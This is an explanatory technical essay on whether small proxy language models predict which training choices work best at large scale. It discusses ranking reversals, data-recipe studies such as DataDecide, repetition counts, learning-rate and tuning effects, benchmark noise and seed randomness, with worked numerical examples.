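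A developer can detect a distractor by testing the two abilities separately. The second invented model in the negation example scores 80 percent on ordinary questions and 26 percent on negated ones. These scores imply that $q$ is 0.6 and $n$ is 0.1, so learning more facts will further lower the model's score on negated questions unless it also gets better at handling negation. The estimate of $n$ is much less precise for the smallest model. With 1,000 negated questions, that model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and dividing by $q = 0.1$ gives an error of 0.16 in $n$, which is larger than $n$ itself. Real tasks may be harder to separate, as Wei and colleagues point out, because the distractor can also affect how well a model does the real task.

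The recovery is harder to foresee than the fall. In the first two invented models $n$ is 0.1, so nothing in their results suggests that it will reach 0.9. Likewise, a developer can measure small models' preference for memorised text, such as how often they complete a proverb in the usual way despite instructions not to, and whether this gets more common with size, but can't tell from those results when larger models will start to follow the instructions.

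When opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, developers can still see them in the results for individual questions. Overlong answers may not show up in a scaling ladder at all. Hakim suggests that large models learn to write at length when developers train them on human ratings that reward thoroughness. If so, proxies that have only gone through pretraining won't show the problem, whatever their size. Nobody has yet established what causes the dips in vision-language models, so a developer wouldn't know what to measure besides the score.

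## Does the better option at small scale stay better at large scale?

A developer who compares two options at small scale can pick the wrong one even if neither score ever changes direction. It is enough for the option that starts behind to improve faster. Suppose two network designs have these invented losses, where $C$ is compute in units of the smallest run:

$$L_A = 2.00 + 1.00\,C^{-0.10} \qquad L_B = 2.00 + 1.10\,C^{-0.12}$$

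| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | A |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.834 | A |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.633 | A |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.480 | B |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.364 | B |

The curves cross where $C^{0.02} = 1.10$, which gives $C = 1.10^{50}$, or about 117. An ordinary scaling law can predict this ranking reversal because both curves keep the same form throughout, so the developer can fit each one to small runs and calculate the crossing in advance. Predicting it correctly matters because B needs only about 4,800 units of compute to reach the loss that A reaches with 10,000.

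However, the forecast depends on measuring an exponent difference of 0.02. Suppose the developer knows that the floor is 2.00 and has runs only at $C = 1$ and $C = 10$. If B's measured loss at $C = 10$ is 0.02 too high, its estimated exponent drops from 0.12 to 0.11, and the predicted crossing moves from 117 to about 18,000. The developer would then wrongly choose A for a target of $C = 10,000$. With an error of 0.04, the fitted curves never cross. In practice the floor is also uncertain, and the forecast for pre-norm and post-norm transformers depended on whether the two curves had the same floor.

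### Ranking 25 data recipes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether crossings like this are common enough to matter when choosing training data. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. Some recipes were well-known collections such as C4, and others were variants of one collection, for example without computer code or with only the top 10 percent of documents as ranked by a quality filter. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of recipes, the winner was the one with the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks at 1 billion parameters.

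The option that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better with 1-billion-parameter models in about 80 percent of the 300 pairs. Training one of the smaller models takes about 2 percent as much compute as training one of the larger ones.

That leaves about 60 wrong pairs. If they were spread evenly, the truly best recipe would lose about 5 of its 24 comparisons and come sixth. Most of the wrong pairs are probably between nearly equal recipes, where a mistake matters little, but decision accuracy counts every wrong pair the same.

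Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and comparing the extrapolated scores. None led to better decisions than ranking the options at a single small size with the same compute. This is surprising, because extrapolation can predict that one option will overtake another at a larger size, which a single-size ranking can't do.

Noise is a likely reason. Suppose each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer has proxies at two sizes, the larger using ten times the compute of the smaller, and the target uses ten times more again. Extending a straight line through the scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives a forecast of $2y_2 - y_1$, whose error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4+1}$, or about 2.2 points. The table shows how often the developer would choose the wrong recipe.

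| True lead of recipe A at the three sizes | Wrong choice using the larger proxy alone | Wrong choice using the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 points | 8% | 26% |
| 3, 1, −1 points | 76% | 38% |

Extrapolation does better when two recipes swap ranks between small and large scale, and worse otherwise. With these numbers, it helps overall only if more than about a third of the pairs swap.

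Magnusson and colleagues take the success of the simple ranking as a sign that relatively few crossings occur. But they also report that the trends they plotted crossed frequently, and that real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise in the evaluation. Both observations could be true if most crossings involve recipes with nearly equal scores. Extrapolation may still be useful, since the eight methods were fairly simple and a less noisy one might do better.

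The ten-task average also hides large differences between tasks. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, no small model ranked the recipes much better than chance, and the only models that did were 1-billion-parameter models stopped partway through training.

Magnusson and colleagues found that small models ranked recipes better when scored by the probability they gave to the right answer instead of by accuracy. The researchers still judged the large models by accuracy. With 0.01 percent of a large model's training compute, about what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model, they could identify the better recipe this way in more than 80 percent of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests. Accuracy had been nearly useless for ranking on the coding tests because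 the small models couldn't solve them. Using probability didn't help on two mathematics tests.

Once the proxies had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to give better rankings than the probability of the right answer. Rankings based on that probability sometimes even got worse as compute grew. A plausible reason is that this probability doesn't take the wrong answers into account.

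### How small can the proxy be?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) studied how small a proxy model can be and still respond to training data similarly to the target model. They trained models of several sizes on ten sets of text and measured their losses on six test sets. For each test set, they calculated the correlation between the small models' ten losses and those of models with 760 million parameters.

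Proxies with 57 million parameters generally tracked the large models closely. They had 13 times fewer parameters and trained on fewer tokens, so they used 175 times less compute. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, still tracked the large models well on four of the six test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The paper states in its introduction that proxies this small tend to predict poorly, but its own results are better than that.

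Some proxies did no better than chance on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their losses on these tasks still rose and fell with those of the large models. A developer may therefore be able to use a small model's loss to compare training texts even when its accuracy can't be extrapolated.

These results look better than the 80 percent in *DataDecide*, but correlation is an easier standard to meet. Suppose a proxy model has losses of 4.00, 3.50 and 3.49 on three recipes, and the target model has losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.61. The correlation is above 0.99, although the best two recipes have swapped places. Six of the ten training sets in this study each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, so some of them probably differed a lot. *DataDecide* included many close variants, which are harder to rank.

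Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to pick individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model from a large pool. Every proxy size they tried, down to 125 million parameters, led to much better results than picking at random. But the benefit had already begun to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the target model's compute. Picking individual examples therefore seems to need a larger proxy than comparing whole collections does.

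There is less evidence about *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to follow instructions. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected several subsets of a pool of instructions and fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on them. The rankings of the subsets at the two model sizes had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers describe this single check as evidence that the rankings are moderately similar but not exactly preserved.

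### A reversal from repeated text

Which amount of repetition works better does reverse with scale, and by a wide margin. A developer with little text on some subject can train on it several times, and has to decide how many. Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied this choice in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of scarce text. The scarce text was always 80 percent of the training tokens and general web text was the rest, so sixteen passes over the scarce text took 2 billion training tokens in total, and eight passes took 1 billion.

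The table gives the loss on held-out text of the same type as the scarce text, which here was formal mathematics and code from the Proof-Pile-2 collection.

| Parameters | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.021 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| 80 million | 0.898 | 0.762 | 0.866 |
| 520 million | 0.917 | 0.843 | 1.367 |

Sixteen passes beat eight at 50 million parameters but lost at both larger sizes. The lead at 50 million was only 0.007, which could be called a tie, but the difference at larger sizes is clear. Wang and Kanamori repeated the comparison at 520 million parameters with new random starting points, and eight passes won all twelve paired runs. A developer who copied the small model's choice would have done twice as much training and got a much worse model. On text derived from Wikipedia, the small model's lead was larger. There, 36 passes beat 24 by 0.064 at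 35 million parameters but lost by 0.139 at 80 million.

The last column of the table also shows a scale reversal, since the loss with sixteen passes got worse with every increase in size. The 520-million-parameter model did far worse than the 50-million-parameter one. The larger models may have done worse because they can memorize more of the repeated text, but the experiments don't establish this. All sizes also used the same learning rate and the same weight decay (a setting that limits the growth of the parameters), so better tuning might prevent some of the damage.

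More passes over the scarce text also meant longer training in this design. To check whether training length alone could explain the damage, Wang and Kanamori trained 50-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens each and varied the share of scarce text. The loss was 0.978 when the models saw the scarce text 32 times and 0.748 when they saw it 16 or 8 times. Since all the models trained for the same length, length can't be the whole explanation. But the models that saw the scarce text less often also saw more general text, which may have helped them.

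The direction of the trend may depend on how training length grows with model size. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study in which Jingwei Li and colleagues kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and found that the best number of passes increased slightly with model size.

### When does a ranking reverse?

Wang and Kanamori write down exactly what has to happen for a ranking to reverse. Let $L_s(r)$ be the loss after $r$ passes at the small size and $L_t(r)$ the loss at the target size. Suppose the larger number of passes, $b$, wins at the small size, and let $a$ be the smaller number. Define the small-scale lead of $b$, and the change in loss between the two sizes, as

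$$m = L_s(a) - L_s(b), \qquad \delta(r) = L_t(r) - L_s(r)$$

Then the benefit of choosing $a$ at the target size is

$$L_t(b) - L_t(a) = \delta(b) - \delta(a) - m$$

In the table above, $a$ is 8 and $b$ is 16. From 50 million to 80 million parameters, the loss with sixteen passes rose by 0.078 and the loss with eight passes fell by 0.033, which shifted the gap between them by 0.111. Sixteen passes had the lower loss by 0.007 at 50 million, so eight passes had the lower loss by 0.104 at 80 million.

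This is an identity, so it holds for any two options and predicts nothing by itself. But it does show that repeating the 50-million-parameter runs a hundred times would give a very precise $m$ and no information about either $\delta$. The developer needs runs at several sizes to see how the options change with scale, and then an assumption about how those changes continue.

Wang and Kanamori's assumption is that repetition has one effect that lowers the loss and another that raises it:

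$$L_N(r) = A(N) + N^{\eta}\,U(r) + N^{\eta+q}\,V(r)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $A(N)$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on repetition. $U$ falls as the number of passes grows, because the model trains for longer. $V$ rises, because the model sees the same text too often. The exponent $q$ is positive, so the harm grows relative to the benefit as models get larger. For a fixed pair of counts, let $S$ be how much more $b$ passes help than $a$ passes, $U(a) - U(b)$, and let $H$ be how much more they harm, $V(b) - V(a)$. The benefit of choosing $a$ is then

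$$L_N(b) - L_N(a) = N^{\eta}\left(H N^{q} - S\right)$$

Both $S$ and $H$ are positive. The bracket can only grow with $N$, so its sign changes at most once. If this model is right, a pair that has switched from $b$ to $a$ will never switch back. The two power laws at the start of this section also never switch back, because curves with a shared floor and different exponents cross exactly once.

A single crossing is easier to forecast than several, but the predicted location can still be far off. When fitted to the differences at 50 million and 80 million parameters, the simplest version of the model, with $\eta = 0$ and $q = 1$, puts the crossing between eight and sixteen passes at about 52 million parameters. It correctly predicts that eight passes will be better at 520 million, but it predicts a difference of 1.7, and the measured difference was 0.52. For four against eight passes, the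 same calculation puts the crossing at about 125 million parameters, yet eight passes were still better at 520 million. Wang and Kanamori's own fit of this simple version also wrongly predicted that four passes would be best for the largest model.

### Keeping three candidates

Wang and Kanamori use the small models to shortlist candidates, then train all of those at the larger size rather than relying on one forecast. They tested this on two other collections, medical articles from PubMed and court opinions from the Caselaw project, with seven possible numbers of passes from 4 to 48. The best number of passes changed a great deal with model size.

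| Text | 35 million | 50 million | 80 million | 200 million | 520 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 48 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Caselaw | 48 | 32 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

To make the list, they calculate how much worse each count is than the best one at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. For each count, they fit a straight line to the three gaps against the logarithm of model size and extend it to the target size. For example, if eight passes trail the best count by 0.30 at 35 million parameters and by 0.10 at 80 million, the line reaches zero at about 120 million. A gap to the best count can't be negative, so they use zero for any larger target. They repeat this for many resamplings of the small runs, average the predicted gaps and list the three counts with the smallest averages.

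Before Wang and Kanamori trained the 520-million-parameter models, the method chose 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for Caselaw. Both lists contained the best of the seven pass counts. Choosing from these lists gave a loss 0.85 lower on PubMed and 2.49 lower on Caselaw than using the count that was best at 80 million parameters. Using the top three counts from 80 million parameters was also worse, by 0.21 and 0.66, because those counts still tended to be too high. Wang and Kanamori also fixed the lists for 200 million parameters in advance, and these again contained the best of the original seven counts.

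These results support keeping several candidates, but they hardly test the method for choosing them. At 520 million parameters, the fixed list 8, 12 and 32 did just as well on both collections, and so did swapping the two collections' lists. There were only seven counts to choose from, and the best were 8 and 12, so many lists would have succeeded.

Using a short list also requires enough compute to train several models at the target size. Wang and Kanamori estimate that their method, including the small runs, would have used 66 percent less compute than training all seven candidates at 520 million parameters. A developer who can train the full-size model only once would have to make the final comparison at an intermediate size, and the ranking could still change above that size.

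### Crossings beyond the largest model

In other comparisons, one option's lead shrinks as models get larger but does not disappear at the sizes researchers have tested. One example is the choice of *optimizer*, the rule that turns the measured errors into changes to the parameters. Language models usually use AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap multiply whole blocks of changes by matrices.

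*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest were all matrix-based. At 100 million parameters, AdamW needed roughly 1.4 times as much training as these optimizers to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only roughly 1.1 times as much.

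Two simple ways of continuing this trend lead to opposite choices. If the speed-up keeps falling by 0.3 for every twelvefold increase in size, it reaches 1.0 at about 2.7 billion parameters, and AdamW is better from then on. If the part above 1.0 shrinks to a quarter with every twelvefold increase, the speed-up is still 1.025 at 14 billion parameters and never falls below 1. Both curves fit the two end points equally well, but the end points do show that developers can't assume a speed-up of 1.4 at larger sizes, and neither can forecasters who count such gains towards AI progress.

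Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, had a similar trend and declined to extrapolate it. The study is about *agents*, which are language models that act by calling software tools, such as a calendar. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the failed call and the error message to the text the model sees, so that the model will try something else. Gumaan measured whether this works by calculating

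$$G = \ln p_{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model writes the failed call, before and after the failure appears in its text. If the record helps, $G$ is positive. It was negative for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so seeing the failure made them more likely to repeat it. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the text at all. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83 percent of the effect remained.

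The larger models generally had less negative values of $G$. A straight line fitted to $G$ against the logarithm of model size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, the size at which the usual practice would begin to discourage repetition. But that is 22 times the size of the largest model in the study. Gumaan refitted the line six times, leaving out a different model each time, and the point where it reached zero ranged from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters. The trend was loose even within the measured range, where a model with 490 million parameters and one with 1.7 billion both had a $G$ of −13.9.

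Gumaan reports the 37.6 billion figure to argue against using it, and relies more on comparisons within model families, where the larger model did better. The range from 20 to 79 billion also assumes that the straight line continues. If larger models start to respond more strongly to the error message itself, the crossing could come earlier. Measuring larger models the same way would be much more informative than refitting the line, and Gumaan notes that it takes only a few hundred evaluations per model.

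### The same rate of errors in different cases

A small model can also correctly predict how often a larger model makes errors but not where those errors occur. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained models with 25 million and 930 million parameters on artificial problems about cause and effect. In each of 50 test problems, $Y$ tends to be low when $X$ is high because a hidden factor affects both, but deliberately raising $X$ raises $Y$. The models received records of both passive observations and deliberate changes to $X$, and had to predict $Y$ for a chosen value of $X$. Xun counted a problem as reversed if the predicted $Y$ fell as $X$ rose.

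| Records the model saw | 25 million parameters | 930 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 19 of 50 reversed | 14 of 44 reversed |
| Deliberate changes only | 4 of 50 reversed | 3 of 50 reversed |

Passive observations misled both models on about a third of the problems, and removing them mostly fixed this. A developer could have learned both facts from the small model alone. The larger model gave unreadable answers on six problems when given both kinds of record.

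But the small and large models mostly reversed different problems. Of the problems that the small model reversed, 17 had readable answers from the large model, and the large model reversed 6 of them. Since it reversed 14 of 44 problems overall, we would expect $17 \times 14/44$, or 5.4, by chance. Random errors in the small model don't explain the low overlap, because when Xun trained a second small model from a different random starting point, 14 of the 18 problems it reversed were ones the first had also reversed.

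The large model's predictions also responded to $X$ two to four times more weakly on average than the small model's. Even when it was given only deliberate changes, the large model got the direction right on 14 problems, compared with 41 for the small model, and on most of the others its predictions barely changed with $X$. Both sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the large model may not have trained for long enough, but Xun leaves the cause open. A better-trained large model might have shared more errors with the small one.

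Results on individual questions sometimes carry over from small models to large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses one question at a time. On most HellaSwag questions, changing the training text affected the losses of their 57-million-parameter proxies much as it affected those of the 760-million-parameter models. The two sizes matched less closely on SQuAD. A developer using a small model's failures to decide what to fix in a large one should therefore first check that the same cases still fail on a model of intermediate size.

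## How many reversals come from poor tuning or noisy measurement?

Nobody has counted how many of the reported reversals would disappear in a better experiment, but some clearly would. In one case, raising the learning rate slightly, without changing the model's size, reversed which of two training texts was better.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of DCLM, a large collection of web text. One was the published version, and the other used a stricter filter that removed more documents with repeated phrases. The published version gave a lower validation loss and a higher average score on five tests at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate.

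Wang and colleagues blame a common practice. Data researchers usually train all their proxies with the same hyperparameters, because this seems fair to every recipe. But the engineers who train the final model tune the hyperparameters for the text they use. If $\ell(D;\lambda)$ is the validation loss after training on text $D$ with hyperparameters $\lambda$, then text $D_1$ is better than $D_2$ when

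$$\min_{\lambda}\,\ell(D_1;\lambda) < \min_{\lambda}\,\ell(D_2;\lambda)$$

The problem also occurs in models with 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a model of that size on each of six mixtures of web pages that an automatic filter had rated as better or worse. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70 percent better-rated pages seemed best. When each mixture had its own best learning rate, the mixture with 50 percent had a loss more than 0.05 lower than the one with 70 percent.

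### Why the learning rate changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta\ell \approx -\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b$$

The first-order term contains the *alignment* $a$, which is large if a step that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the validation text. The second contains the curvature $b$, which measures how quickly the benefit wears off as the step gets longer. (In symbols, $a = \nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{train}}$ and $b = \nabla\ell_{\text{train}}^{T}\,H\,\nabla\ell_{\text{train}}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss.)

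In an invented example, text A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 10$, and text B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 4$.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.018 | −0.015 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.050 | −0.060 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.000 | −0.080 | B |

The ranking changes where the two terms balance, at $\eta = 2(1.0-0.8)/(10-4)$, or about 0.067. Below that rate, the curvature matters less as the rate shrinks, so the ranking doesn't change again. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a very small learning rate.

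But the small-rate ranking isn't necessarily the right one. In the example, A's best rate is 0.10, which lowers the loss by 0.050, and B's is 0.20, which lowers it by 0.080. B is the better text when each has its own best rate, yet a proxy with a tiny rate would rank A higher.

Wang and colleagues proved a theorem connecting the two rankings for a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough, the learning rate small enough and training long enough, the ranking of two texts will very probably match that of an infinitely wide network. Training a real language model changes all its layers, so the case for the remedy rests mainly on experiments.

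### Testing the remedy on 23 recipes

The experiments compared 23 data recipes, including different mixtures of sources, quality filters and rules for removing repetition. For every recipe, Wang and colleagues tuned the target models over a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

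At the usual learning rates, the proxies' ranking of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned 774-million-parameter model. At rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92 for proxies from all three model families tested. It was above 0.95 with a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target. The paper is inconsistent about the learning rate for this last result, giving $10^{-5}$ in the introduction and $10^{-6}$ in the figure caption, but both are in the range it recommends, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$.

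If the recipes' losses are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90 percent, or about half as many errors. The 78 percent is close to the 80 percent in *DataDecide*, which used the same hyperparameters for every recipe. A smaller learning rate might not have fixed half of the errors in *DataDecide*, though, because the two studies compared different recipes and *DataDecide* didn't tune its large models for each recipe either.

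To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues added up the alignment term over the first 2,000 training steps of each proxy and ranked the recipes by the total. Even at high learning rates, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target's ranking, while the correlation for the proxies' actual losses fell below 0.4. The alignment term therefore seems to contain most of the useful information, which larger steps obscure.

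The choice of validation text is a concern because the main comparison used the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and ten of the 23 recipes were variants of it. Alignment partly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so a small learning rate can't solve the problem Lourie, Hu and Cho found with CoQA, where the better training text depended on the validation text. But rankings on the five downstream tests generally improved too, so resemblance to the Pile can't explain the whole result.

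The experiments also used no repeated text. A proxy with a tiny learning rate probably memorizes very little, so it might not show the harm that Wang and Kanamori found when larger models were trained on the same text sixteen times.

### How much tuning do small models need?

Developers who change the model instead of the data can tune the small models thoroughly, but this takes far more runs than most researchers try. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on one collection of web text. For each run, they picked the learning rate, the batch size and five other hyperparameters at random. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and compared its forecasts with the best results at the larger sizes.

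With 4 random configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared at 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. We can use these shares to calculate the chance that a search finds at least one such configuration.

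| Configurations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

Coming within 0.1 bits per character is also a loose standard. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character equals 0.28 in loss per token, which is most of the 0.35 improvement from the last increase in scale in the first section's invented ladder. A search can easily meet this standard and still be too imprecise for a forecast. With thorough tuning, the fitted law was off by only about 0.004 bits per character at 268 million parameters.

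Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and the law looked reasonable under all of them. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run reduced the squared error of the forecast by 98 percent, but the law was recognizable without this step.

### Why tuning gets easier with size

Lourie and colleagues explain the difference by the *effective number of hyperparameters*, $\gamma$. A training run may have seven settings, but near the optimum the loss may depend on only one or two combinations of them. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped there, the share of random configurations whose loss is in the lowest fraction $x$ of the bowl's range is

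$$P = x^{\gamma/2}$$

For the lowest tenth, $P$ is 32 percent if $\gamma = 1$, 10 percent if $\gamma = 2$ and 3 percent if $\gamma = 3$. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a search that needs 100 runs when $\gamma = 2$ would take about 14 when $\gamma = 1$ and almost 900 when $\gamma = 3$.

In their experiments, $\gamma$ fell as models grew, eventually reaching one. They don't know exactly why, and they note that the pattern could change if developers define the hyperparameters differently. Large models may be less sensitive partly because any reasonable settings should bring the loss down to the irreducible error given unlimited parameters and data, so the penalty for imperfect settings has to shrink eventually.

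The models that need the most runs also take the least compute to train. If the training text grows in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Running 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes would take about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run, or about two-thirds with the extra training used to lower the learning rate at several points in each run.

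Skipping this search can make a reversal appear where none exists. Suppose a developer measures an option's loss at four model sizes, each twice the last, fits a power law without a floor and extends it by three more doublings. By a formula that Lourie and colleagues take from ordinary regression, the logarithm of the forecast is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the four losses, with weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6 from smallest to largest. The smallest model's weight is negative, so if poor tuning raises that model's loss, the forecast will be too low. The option will seem to improve faster with size than it really does.

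Now suppose option B's loss is 2 percent higher than option A's at every size. If poor tuning raises the measured loss of B's smallest model by another 3 percent, the forecast loss for B drops by about 3.2 percent, and B seems to overtake A. The developer would see a ranking reversal caused only by the poor tuning of one small model.

### When the winner depends on the floor

Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm transformers, but even thorough tuning didn't settle which was better, because the extrapolated winner depended on whether the two designs had the same irreducible error.

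The invented losses below show how this can happen. Pre-norm loss follows $2.00 + 1.00\,C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute. The other columns are two possible fits to the same post-norm measurements, $1.95 + 1.09\,C^{-0.14}$ and $2.00 + 1.04\,C^{-0.1495}$.

| Compute | Pre-norm | Post-norm, own floor | Post-norm, shared floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.040 | 3.040 |
| 10 | 2.708 | 2.740 | 2.737 |
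| 100 | 2.501 | 2.522 | 2.522 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.126 | 2.108 | 2.132 |

A developer may have data only up to $C = 100$. Over that range, the two post-norm fits differ by at most 0.003, but they predict different winners at larger scales. Far beyond the data, the power-law terms become small, so the comparison is mostly between the two floors.

Lourie and colleagues found that small models give very poor estimates of this floor. They fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. In the comparison of the two designs, the fits with separate and shared floors predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the predictions didn't show which assumption was better.

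Post-norm may also have needed more tuning than it got. Many of its runs clustered around a second, worse loss even at the largest size, and Lourie and colleagues think that further tuning could improve its scaling law. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pre-norm would have the lower loss if both designs were perfectly tuned.

Their method also applies only to changes in the model, because lower loss may not mean better capabilities when the training data changes. Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments currently have limited ability to predict the effects of changing the data. That seems a little too pessimistic, because comparing task scores directly worked well in *DataDecide*.

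### Signal and noise in a test

A well-tuned proxy can still give the wrong ranking if the test is too noisy to separate the options. Heineman and colleagues measure this risk with two quantities. For a group of models trained with similar compute, let $m_j$ be the final score of model $j$ and $\bar m$ the average score. Then

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of one model's last few scores}}{\text{mean of those scores}}$$

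The "last few scores" come from checkpoints saved near the end of a single training run. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder part of ARC varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. A developer comparing two recipes on this test could get a different winner by stopping the runs slightly earlier.

The ratio of signal to noise matters more than either quantity alone. Suppose 25 recipes score between 40 and 50 on a test, with an average of 45, and each run's scores vary by 0.5 points. Dividing the 10-point range and the 0.5-point variation by the average gives a signal of 0.22 and noise of 0.011, so the ratio is 20. If the recipes all score between 44 and 46, with the same noise, the ratio is only 4.

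Heineman and colleagues used the models from *DataDecide* to compare this signal-to-noise ratio with decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small models rank correctly. Across tests, the ratio accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy (a correlation of 0.79). Signal alone and noise alone were both poor predictors.

A developer can reduce the noise by averaging the scores of several late checkpoints instead of using only the last. This takes almost no extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues did it for both small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of 30 tests rose slightly, from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.

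Changing the score helped much more. *Bits per byte* measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. The table compares bits per byte with each test's usual score when 150-million-parameter models are used to rank recipes for 1-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Correct pairs, usual score | Correct pairs, bits per byte |
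|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

On the two mathematics tests, the usual score was no better than a coin toss, because models this small rarely get the answer right. A reader could easily mistake such a result for a ranking reversal.

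However, the table overstates how much a developer gains, because the paper uses the same score to rank both the small and the large models. The 90 percent on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. It doesn't show whether the large model also solves more problems, and on two mathematics tests in *DataDecide*, small models' probabilities didn't help to predict that.

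Noise also limits how well anyone can check a forecast. Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tests, and their errors tended to be larger on tests where the model's score varied more between checkpoints. If a score varies by 2 percent between checkpoints, a forecast within 1 percent of it is partly luck.

### Luck in the training run

Averaging checkpoints from one run can't remove differences between runs. Each run starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the *seed* sets both. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that the seed can determine whether a model learns a skill.

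The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Some models well below the size where the jump occurred also succeeded, so it didn't mark the smallest size that could learn the skill.

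If a share $p$ of the runs succeed, with average score $s$, and the rest average $f$, then the overall average is

$$\bar m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a training run succeeds rises from 10 to 30 to 60 to 90 percent over four model sizes, and that successful runs score 80 while the others score 0. The average score rises steadily from 8 to 24, 48 and 72. But a developer who trains one model per size sees only zeros and 80s. The most likely sequence is 0, 0, 80, 80, which looks like emergence. In about 25 percent of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds, and the developer sees a scale reversal even though $p$ never fell.

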